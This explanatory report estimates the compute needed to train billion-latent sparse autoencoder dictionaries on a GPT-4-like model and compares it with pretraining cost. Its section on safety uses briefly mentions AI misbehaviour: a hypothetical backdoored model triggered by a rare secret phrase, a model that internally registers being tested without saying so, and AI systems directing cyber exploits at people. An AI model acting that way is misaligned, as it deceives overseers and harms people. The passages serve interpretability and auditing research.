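# The projected cost of billion-latent dictionaries compared with frontier pretraining

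## Sparse dictionaries and the runs of 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a language model. It rebuilds each state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large learned set called a dictionary. Researchers hope that many latents match concepts the language model uses, such as a city, a bug in code, or sarcasm, so that a person could look up which ones are active at a given word.

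In 2024 OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents and Anthropic trained one of 34 million, each on its own commercial model. Both companies thought their dictionaries were far from complete. Anthropic also said that a complete one would take more computation than training the language model had. Whether this is true depends on several quantities, and the companies have published only some of them.

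### What a dictionary decomposes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that point, and the number of components in the vector is the width, d. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers.

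The components are hard to interpret one at a time because each concept involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Anthropic described this difficulty in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), the public announcement of its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind the announcement, rests on two hypotheses about why this happens. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept (a "feature") as a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

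A space of 12,288 dimensions has room for only 12,288 directions at exact right angles, but two directions picked at random in it overlap by only about 0.009 (one over the square root of the width). Superposition could work because the space has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps still cause interference. If 300 random features of equal strength are active at once, their overlaps with some other feature add up to about 0.16 of one feature's strength, which a network can tolerate. If a million were active, the figure would be about 9, and the interference would overwhelm the signal. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features are active at any moment. Because there are more features than dimensions, no set of 12,288 directions can give each feature its own, a point that *Feature Superposition in Neural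 Networks* (2026) makes in general form. The dictionary therefore has to be larger than the width.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons that first suggested it, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Older evidence suggests that dictionaries find something other than neurons. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. That doesn't settle whether latents or neurons are better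 to study. If Cammarata is right, though, the case for billion-latent dictionaries is weaker regardless of their cost.

### How the autoencoder works

Take one activation, x. The encoder subtracts a learned offset and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent. This gives n scores, where n is the dictionary size, and each score measures how strongly x points along that latent's row. A selection step keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then takes the k matching columns of a second matrix, weights each by its score, adds them up and restores the offset. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-4:

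$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the offset. Training adjusts all three to reduce the squared error between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, without specifying which concepts to find.

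The encoder must score every latent to find the k to keep, even though almost all of z ends up as zero. This scoring is the main reason large dictionaries take so much compute. Sparse kernels, low-level code that skips the arithmetic for inactive latents, reduce the compute for most of the other steps but not for this one.

Templeton and colleagues instead used an encoder that zeroes negative scores and a training objective that penalizes total activation. The penalty pushes most latents to zero without fixing how many stay active. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. Gao and colleagues preferred a fixed k partly because such a penalty also shrinks the remaining activations toward zero.

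Templeton and colleagues call the units of their dictionary "features", so their "34 million features" are latents in the sense above. "Latent" is the safer word because it doesn't assume that a unit matches something the model really represents, which is what the method is supposed to establish. Researchers also choose the dictionary size, so it need not be close to the number of features in the model, which nobody knows.

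### The two runs

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer near the end that was rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The run used 40 billion tokens in 64-token sequences, and they split the autoencoder 512 ways across processors. They didn't have the compute to train it until it stopped improving.

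Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model from March 2024. They expected to find abstract features there, and they chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the network's other internal layers and so takes less compute to work on. For the largest run, they extrapolated from smaller runs to choose the number of training steps, aiming for the lowest loss at a fixed compute budget.

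| Subject model | Latents | Dead | Live latents (calculated) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 40 billion |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | not published |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | not published |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million | not published |

Both teams counted a latent as dead if it went 10 million tokens without activating. A latent that is never selected contributes nothing to the reconstruction and gets no correction from the error, so it tends to stay inactive, while the encoder still spends compute scoring it. The problem grows with dictionary size. When Templeton and colleagues went from 4 million to 34 million latents, an eightfold increase, the number of live latents rose only a little over fourfold. OpenAI's dictionary is half as large as Anthropic's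 biggest but has more live latents.

Gao and colleagues credit two changes with reducing the number of dead latents. They initialize each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, and they add a second training objective that uses the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The extra objective increases compute by about 10%. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

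The 10-million-token rule for dead latents may not work for a much larger dictionary. With 32 latents active per token, the average latent in a dictionary of a billion fires about once in 34 million tokens, so a healthy latent for a rare concept would count as dead. With 300 active, the average is once in 3.6 million. Training at that size will require a longer window.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older, more lenient measure, which uses the model's performance with those activations set to zero as its baseline. The compute comparison is more informative, and it shows a large gap. More latents would presumably close part of that gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the team's scaling fits improved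 when they allowed for some error that no dictionary size removes.

Outsiders cannot work out the exact compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 run or Anthropic's Sonnet runs. OpenAI published the dictionary size and token count but not GPT-4's width or number of layers. Of these figures, Anthropic published only the dictionary sizes. It also withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition.

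### The largest dictionary so far

A search of papers and lab publications up to December 2026 found no single dictionary with a stated size above Anthropic's 33,554,432 latents, though a larger one may well exist inside a company. Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026) reports a February post in which Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, mentioned training the largest sparse autoencoders to date. The only size in the article is the 34 million latents of 2024, and the post may refer to that run.

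Public releases, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, provide many small dictionaries spread across the layers of small models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 14 processors. The "millions" in the title must be a total across many dictionaries, since the larger size is only about one five-hundredth that of Anthropic's biggest dictionary.

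Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from its long-term agenda of fully decomposing models toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. No lab has announced plans to build a complete dictionary, so for now its cost matters mostly for judging what the method could ever do.

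### The claim and its premises

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and they had no estimate of the total. They wrote that getting all of them, in all layers, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and asked for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's announcement also said that the compute for a full set would "vastly exceed" that used to train the model, but it left out the words "in all layers". The omission matters because the compute is far more likely to exceed that used for training if it covers a hundred layers rather than one.

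OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), published two weeks later, gives a rough number of features but no comparison with pretraining. OpenAI wrote that to map the concepts in a frontier model fully, "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features", which it said would be hard even with its improved methods.

Neither company showed a calculation. Written out, the claim is that the following cost ratio is well above one:

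$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{L \times c \times n \times d \times T}{C_{\text{pretraining}}}$$

L is the number of layers that get a dictionary, n is the dictionary size, d is the width, and T is the number of training tokens. The constant c is the number of arithmetic operations per latent, per activation component, per token. It is small, and sparse kernels make it smaller. The denominator is the compute used to pretrain the subject model, the language model under study. Both the numerator and the denominator are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the subject model to produce the activations.

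Each factor in the estimate is an assumption that could be wrong. The dictionary size is the least certain, since "billions or trillions" spans a factor of a thousand and the ratio grows at least in proportion to it. The token budget is nearly as uncertain, because a larger dictionary needs more text to learn rare features, and how much more is extrapolated from far smaller runs. Covering every layer multiplies the compute by the number of layers, unless neighbouring layers can share a dictionary. The compute per latent depends on engineering and is the easiest factor to pin down. More pretraining compute makes the claim harder to satisfy, but a larger model is usually also wider and deeper, which increases the compute its dictionaries need, and Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

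### A reference case

Since neither lab published enough to fill in the formula, the projections below are original arithmetic on an assumed model, roughly like GPT-4.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Width (d) | 12,288 | GPT-3's width; GPT-4's is unpublished |
| Layers (L) | 100 | Assumption, close to GPT-3's 96 |
| Pretraining compute | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Assumption, in line with outside estimates for GPT-4 |
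| Pretraining tokens | 13 trillion | Assumption, in line with outside estimates for GPT-4 |
| Dictionary size per layer (n) | $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion | Chosen from the low end of OpenAI's range |
| Token budget (T) | 600 billion | Extrapolated from the 16-million run |

For GPT-4 itself, every entry is an assumption, and the token budget is the most doubtful. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the tokens needed for training to converge grow roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65. The reference dictionary is 67 times the size of theirs, so it would need about 15 times as many tokens. That raises 40 billion tokens to about 600 billion, or just under 5% of the assumed pretraining text.

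There are two reasons to think this estimate is too low. The 40-billion-token run had not converged, so the estimate starts from too few tokens. The exponent also cannot hold forever, as Gao and colleagues point out, because if tokens grow more slowly than latents, each latent has less and less text to learn from. Their run had 2,500 tokens per latent, while the reference case has about 560.

A single reference dictionary takes about a thousand times the compute of OpenAI's 16-million-latent run from 2024, because it has 67 times the latents and trains on 15 times the tokens at the same width. The reference case requires a hundred such dictionaries.

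## How many latents a complete dictionary would need

The reference case uses a dictionary of $2^{30}$ latents for each layer. So far, the only support for that number is that it is near the low end of OpenAI's "billions or trillions". There is fairly good evidence that reaching rare concepts takes about a billion latents, but much weaker evidence for any particular total, and there may be no fixed number that would make a dictionary complete.

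### Latents trained, latents alive and features

A complete dictionary would need as many latents as the model has features, a number nobody has measured. The number of latents trained determines the compute spent, but only those still alive at the end of training can contribute to the dictionary's coverage.

People often confuse the number of latents trained with the number still alive or the number of features in the model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic trained roughly that many latents, but only about 12 million were alive at the end of training, and some of those may share a feature with other latents or match nothing in the model.

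The reference case assumes that 7% of the dictionary's latents die, as in OpenAI's run, which would leave almost exactly a billion live ones. If 65% died, as in Anthropic's largest run, about 380 million would be left. Even 65% may be too low at that size. Across Anthropic's three dictionaries, the number of live latents rose roughly as the number trained to the power 0.7 (calculated from the published death rates). On that trend, a billion live latents would take roughly 20 billion trained ones. The evidence for this projection is weak, because it rests on three dictionaries from one training recipe, and OpenAI's recipe avoided most of the loss at 16 million latents. Nobody has published a test of either recipe anywhere near a billion.

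### Why the estimates start at a billion

Chris Olah argued for a far larger dictionary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. He put the number of features resolved by Anthropic's largest dictionary at 13 million, slightly above the earlier paper's count of live latents. These included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion.

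The factor of a hundred applies to San Francisco, but data from Templeton and colleagues give good reason to think the rest of the dictionary would need to grow to match. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which ones had a latent. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that named it and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description identified the concept. They also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

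Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept was as likely as not to have a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped. They concluded that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

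A dictionary trained on general text learns concepts in rough order of frequency, whatever the subject. To include coffee shops that appear in the text a hundred times less often than neighbourhoods, it also has to include equally rare proteins, footballers and software libraries, so the whole dictionary grows a hundredfold.

Under the same rule, choosing a dictionary size means choosing the rarest concept researchers will look for. The table applies the rule to the reference case's 13 trillion pretraining tokens. The calculations are this report's own, and every row after the first extrapolates well beyond the data.

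| Appearances in 13 trillion tokens | Frequency | Live latents for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | one in 12 million | 12 million (Anthropic's largest) |
| 13,000 | one in a billion | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | one in 13 billion | 13 billion |
| 100 | one in 130 billion | 130 billion |
| 10 | one in 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

By this measure, a billion latents is a modest target. The rarest concepts it would cover appear 13,000 times in pretraining, and a large model can plausibly learn concepts that appear far less often. OpenAI's "trillions" of latents would extend to concepts that appear about ten times. Rarer concepts also require more training text, which further increases the compute.

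The rule was tested only on names of things, so it may not carry over to abstractions such as sarcasm. The counts came from searching for the exact word, which inflates the figure for an element like lead, whose name has other meanings. Because the dictionary's training text resembled Sonnet's own, Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's text or in Sonnet's mattered. If it is the dictionary's, researchers could capture a rare subject with a smaller dictionary by training it on text rich in that subject.

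The weakest step in Olah's argument is the inference from what a model knows to which features it has. A model could answer questions about a coffee shop by combining directions for coffee, a neighbourhood and small businesses, without having a direction for that shop. Templeton and colleagues described how a dictionary can do the same, identifying New York City with one latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet they found latents for only about 60% of them. But Sonnet may represent a missing borough as a combination of other features, in which case there is no borough feature for a larger dictionary to find.

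However, Olah also suggested that models may have "memorization features", each tied to a specific passage of text, and that these could be extremely numerous and extremely rare. He compared very rare features to dark matter. They could make up most of the features in a network, though each would be less important, and researchers might never resolve them without a large gain in efficiency.

Amodei's essay gives a similar figure, that there "may actually be a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He doesn't derive the number or specify whether it covers one layer or the whole model, a distinction that greatly affects the cost. Since Amodei and Olah work at the same company, the estimate is probably not independent of Olah's argument.

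### What the reconstruction error adds

Running a model on its dictionary's reconstructions provides another kind of evidence. In this test, GPT-4 dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute, a comparatively good result for OpenAI's dictionary. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best dictionaries of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute, and noted that inserting dictionaries at several layers could reduce it further. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper, basically agreed with measuring the damage this way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting lost accuracy into compute.

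A rough calculation suggests that missing rare features could do a good part of this damage, even though each one hardly ever appears. Suppose the nth most common concept appears once in every n tokens, which is what Anthropic's data would imply if each live latent matched one concept. Then the concepts ranked between 12 million and 1.2 billion together appear about 4.6 times per token (the natural logarithm of 100), compared with about 17 times for all the more common ones, so they make up about a fifth of all appearances.

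Missing features are not the only possible cause, though. OpenAI stopped the run before the dictionary had converged, and a limit on active latents discards information even when the right latents exist. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries that helps to separate these effects. It gives the error after training to convergence for a dictionary of n latents with k active per token:

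$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The error is on a scale where 1 is the result of always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second doesn't depend on n at all, so it is a floor. With 32 active latents the formula reduces to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

which gives these values (calculated):

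| Dictionary size | Error | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{24}$, about 17 million | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion | 0.250 | 0.051 |
| $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion | 0.215 | 0.016 |
| No limit | 0.199 | 0 |

Halving the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents, so going from 16 million to a billion would remove roughly half of it. Removing 90% would take about 24 trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond OpenAI's data, which stop at 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues also found that, when the number of active latents is fixed, the damage to GPT-4's predictions falls as a power law in this error. A billion-latent dictionary should therefore do better than the 10% result, but nobody has published an estimate of how much better.

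The formula doesn't support reading the table as progress toward a full set of features. If GPT-4 had a definite number of features, one might expect the error to stop falling once the dictionary included them all. A power law has no such point, so the fit can't be used to estimate how many latents a complete dictionary would need.

The error also changes for reasons unrelated to how many features the dictionary contains. With 16 million latents, the formula gives an error of 0.23 if 128 are active instead of 32, which is lower than a billion latents achieve with 32 active. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent, by having a latent in every possible direction, and would reveal nothing about the model. For activations with no structure, reducing the error to 0.2 this way would take about $10^{4300}$ latents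 at the reference width, far more than any real dictionary has. But a real dictionary can still lower its error slightly by adding latents that cover more directions, even if they reveal nothing about the model.

The floor describes the trend over dictionary sizes that researchers can train. It can't be a strict limit, since an infinite dictionary would have no error. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need a floor, and they suggested that activations may contain noise, or structure that sparse directions don't capture well. If so, part of the damage to GPT-4's predictions would remain at any affordable dictionary size.

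A more direct test is to look for features that people already expect a model to have. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and measured how well the best single latent did on each one. In GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, larger dictionaries generally did better. This is better evidence that larger dictionaries add real features than lower reconstruction error is. But the test covers only properties chosen in advance, so it can't show how many others there are.

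### Whether there is a number to find

Counting features assumes that they come in separate units, but some latents split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, so growth added new features as well as splitting existing ones.

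The San Francisco family grew elevenfold while the number of live latents grew about twelvefold. One family can't establish a pattern, but if features generally split in proportion to dictionary size, the number of latents needed will keep growing. The larger dictionary captures real detail if the eleven latents correspond to distinctions the model makes, such as between districts, but if they divide a single feature arbitrarily, the extra compute was wasted.

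A model with even one curved feature has infinitely many directions to count. For example, the days of the week may lie on something like a loop. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, seven points can't fully describe the loop. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Olah described one as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is more real than the others.

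In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the error kept falling as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, up to dozens of latents. For some other shapes, the error could keep falling up to thousands of latents. Because training rewards any reduction in error, an added latent in a large dictionary might divide a common curve more finely instead of representing a rare feature.

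Their model has two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error that remains on a feature with m latents falls as $m^{-\beta}$. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for instance, a dictionary 64 times as large finds only about 21 times as many features. In one of their simulations, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was a single direction. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the manifold took up nearly all the other latents.

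Michaud and colleagues didn't establish whether real dictionaries behave this way, and the published curves aren't enough to determine this either. In their model, the error falls as N to the power −s, where s is the smaller of α and β. Their equations imply that the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N to the power −(1+s). OpenAI's error curve and Anthropic's frequency data would therefore each look the same whether α or β was smaller.

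Michaud and colleagues found some reason for optimism when they used shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre. The autoencoders soon stopped splitting these shapes across more latents. Olah had argued that features that combine by addition should have this geometry, because the model would use distance from zero to represent how strongly a feature is present.

The dispute has a limited effect on the projected cost, because Anthropic's rule relates the rarest concept a dictionary can capture to its number of live latents, including any that divide a curve into segments. If the rule continues to hold, capturing a one-in-a-billion concept takes about a billion live latents, whether the dictionary has found a billion features or 30 million. Nobody can say what a complete dictionary would contain, so the $2^{30}$ latents in the reference case are best understood as the number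 needed to capture concepts that rare.

Work on neurons in late 2026 casts doubt on counting hidden directions at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In one of its results, as summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. With GPT-3's proportions, a layer in the reference case has 49,152 neurons, about one for every 22,000 latents in its dictionary.

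*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also drew on companion work that found open models spread facts across many neurons. That fits the suspicion that models represent a coffee shop as a combination rather than a separate unit. The finding doesn't refute the case for large dictionaries, because a combination of neurons can be a single direction in the residual stream. But if researchers can read the combinations directly from the neurons, they don't need a separate latent for each one.

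### Whether safety work needs a complete dictionary

Many researchers now doubt that a complete dictionary is worth pursuing, however many latents it would need. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for developing AI safely. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (whether the model recognises that it is being tested) as an example that had influenced him. Such a question concerns one concept, which investigators can name before they start.

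Shone and Dunlap's results support this view. The researchers picked out individual neurons in open models without a dictionary or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

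The usual reply is that the most important problems may be ones nobody thought to name. Testingthewaters, answering the claims about neurons, recalled that researchers took up this work partly because developers kept discovering capabilities and harmful behaviours in models long after training them, and wanted to find such problems earlier. In the long run, Amodei similarly wants a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards, and a list of concepts drawn up in advance can't do that alone.

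This argument supports broad coverage better than it supports a billion latents. Templeton and colleagues already found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias with dictionaries of 34 million latents or fewer, presumably because people often write about these subjects. Other worrying cases are too rare even for a billion latents. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase that appears once in ten trillion tokens of ordinary text. By Anthropic's rule, a general dictionary would need about ten trillion live latents to have an even chance of including that phrase. An auditor would do better to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. A billion-latent dictionary would mainly help with concepts that appear between once in 12 million and once in a billion tokens and that nobody has thought to look for. Nobody has shown how many of a model's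 dangerous tendencies fall in that range.

Methods other than dictionaries can also find something unexpected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Nobody has to list the possible concepts beforehand, because the first copy can write any description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true. The method also explains one activation at a time, so it can't provide an inventory of everything the model represents.

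Some researchers still want to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really going on inside it. The progress it cites is in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including through work on circuit sparsity, so even this ambition doesn't depend on ever-larger dictionaries.

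Anthropic, which made the original claim about cost, no longer treats a complete account as its first priority. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team would concentrate on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey's reasons include a series of real incidents, such as AI systems directing cyber exploits at real people, and new models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigating an incident often requires finding out what the model was thinking when it acted. That takes the features relevant to one episode, though some of them may well be rare ones that no existing dictionary contains.

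## The compute to train one dictionary

In the cost-ratio formula, the compute to train one dictionary is c × n × d × T. The constant c comes from counting the steps of training and lies between 2 and 12, depending on how well the code exploits sparsity. The token budget, T, is much less certain. For a billion latents, the published runs support estimates from 40 billion to 70 trillion tokens, and the compute is proportional to T.

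### Counting the operations

The encoder and the decoder each have n × d weights. Multiplying an activation by one of these matrices takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 2 × n × d FLOP. Training on one token involves six steps of that size. The table lists them with their cost in ordinary (dense) code and in code that skips inactive latents. k is the number of active latents per token, and B is the number of tokens in a batch, the group processed between weight updates. The entries are calculated from OpenAI's description of its code.

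| Step | What it produces | Dense | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | A score for every latent | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder, forward | The reconstruction | 2nd | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | Corrections to the decoder's columns | 2nd | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | The effect of each latent on the error | 2nd | 2kd |
| Encoder gradient | Corrections to the encoder's rows | 2nd | 2kd |
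| Offset gradient | A correction to the offset subtracted at the start | 2nd | 2nd/B |
| Total | | 12nd | about 2nd |

The dense total matches the usual rule for language models, which *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) gives as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A dictionary has 2nd weights, so six operations per weight come to 12nd. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives 10nd for a simpler linear autoencoder, because that autoencoder doesn't need the last step in the table. OpenAI's design needs that step because its learned offset comes before the encoder.

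The same rule gives far too low an answer if someone applies it to a dictionary the way researchers apply it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. For those models, *Sparse Layers are Critical* counts only the parameters that a token uses and ignores the small router that chooses the subnetworks. A dictionary's encoder does the router's job, but it contains half of all the weights, so it can't be left out. Counting only the active latents would give 12kd, which is too low by a factor of 5.6 million for the reference dictionary with 32 active latents.

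### What sparse kernels save

The decoder rebuilds an activation from only the k columns whose latents are active, so the code can skip the other columns. It also needs to correct only these k columns, since no others contributed to the error. The selection step blocks the gradient from reaching any latent it set to zero, so the code needs the latent gradient at only k positions and corrects only k rows of the encoder.

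Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels to do this. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and they used it for the decoder's forward pass and for the gradients of the encoder and decoder matrices. The other computes only selected entries of the product of two dense matrices, and they used it for the latent gradient. The offset's gradient involves the whole encoder, so they summed the score gradients across the batch and multiplied the sum by the encoder's weights once, instead of once per token. Most of their experiments had 131,072 tokens in a batch, which reduced the multiplication by a factor of 131,072.

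The encoder's forward pass stays dense because the code must compute the scores to determine which ones it could have skipped. Avoiding that work would require a way to rule out latents with less computation, such as routing each activation to one part of the dictionary, as *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that most earlier efficiency work focused on the decoder and left this pass at full size.

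With 16 million latents and 32 active, the other five steps together take about one 65,000th as much arithmetic as the encoder's forward pass. The total is therefore effectively 2·n·d, a sixth of the dense total, which is where OpenAI's theoretical saving of "up to 6x" comes from. Better sparse kernels can't lower it further, because almost all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder. The saving also hardly depends on k, since raising the number of active latents from 32 to 300 would add less than a hundredth of a percent to the arithmetic.

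Actual running time may fall by less than a factor of six. Processors handle large dense multiplications very efficiently, while sparse steps fetch scattered pieces of memory and do little work on each. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a study of language models with mostly zero weights, reports compute both with and without the savings from sparsity because current sparse training code often falls short of the ideal speedup. OpenAI's extra objective for dead latents may be another example. Gao and colleagues put its overhead at about 10%, but counting its operations gives about 0.2% at 16 million latents. Either the 10% comes from smaller dictionaries, or the sparse steps run much more slowly than expected from their operation counts.

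Moving data between processors also takes time. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested faster decoding for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. On 128 GPUs, one version ran 1.9 times as fast as the baseline even though it didn't skip the arithmetic for inactive latents. It was faster because the processors exchanged active latents instead of full-width reconstructions, and because each processor read a smaller share of the decoder's weights. Gao and colleagues found that at the largest sizes a naive implementation could be ten times slower than their optimised one, a larger difference than the sixfold saving in arithmetic. The projections below use 2nd as the ideal compute and give the dense compute, 12nd, alongside it.

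### The compute of the 2024 runs

OpenAI's GPT-4 run can serve as a worked example, with two assumptions. GPT-4's width is unpublished, so the calculation uses the reference width of 12,288. It also takes "16 million" to mean $2^{24}$, or 16.8 million, because the other dictionary sizes that OpenAI gives exactly are powers of two. With 40 billion tokens, the ideal cost is

$$2 \times 2^{24} \times 12{,}288 \times 4 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.65 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

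and the dense cost is six times that, $9.9 \times 10^{22}$. The real figure probably lies between them, and it would move in proportion if GPT-4's width turned out to be different.

The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic's 34-million-latent run. Templeton and colleagues say that compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, but they didn't publish the number of steps, the batch size, or the width of Claude 3 Sonnet.

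The best available lower bound comes from the training recipe that Anthropic described a month earlier, in April 2024. Its default was 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens each, or 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens in total. If the 34-million run used the smaller amount with ideal kernels, it took about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP at the reference width. If it used as many tokens per latent as OpenAI's run, with dense code, it took about $4 \times 10^{23}$, more than a thousand times as much. The lower estimate is probably too low, because the team chose the number of steps for this run by extrapolating from smaller runs, and 0.4 billion tokens would be only 12 per latent.

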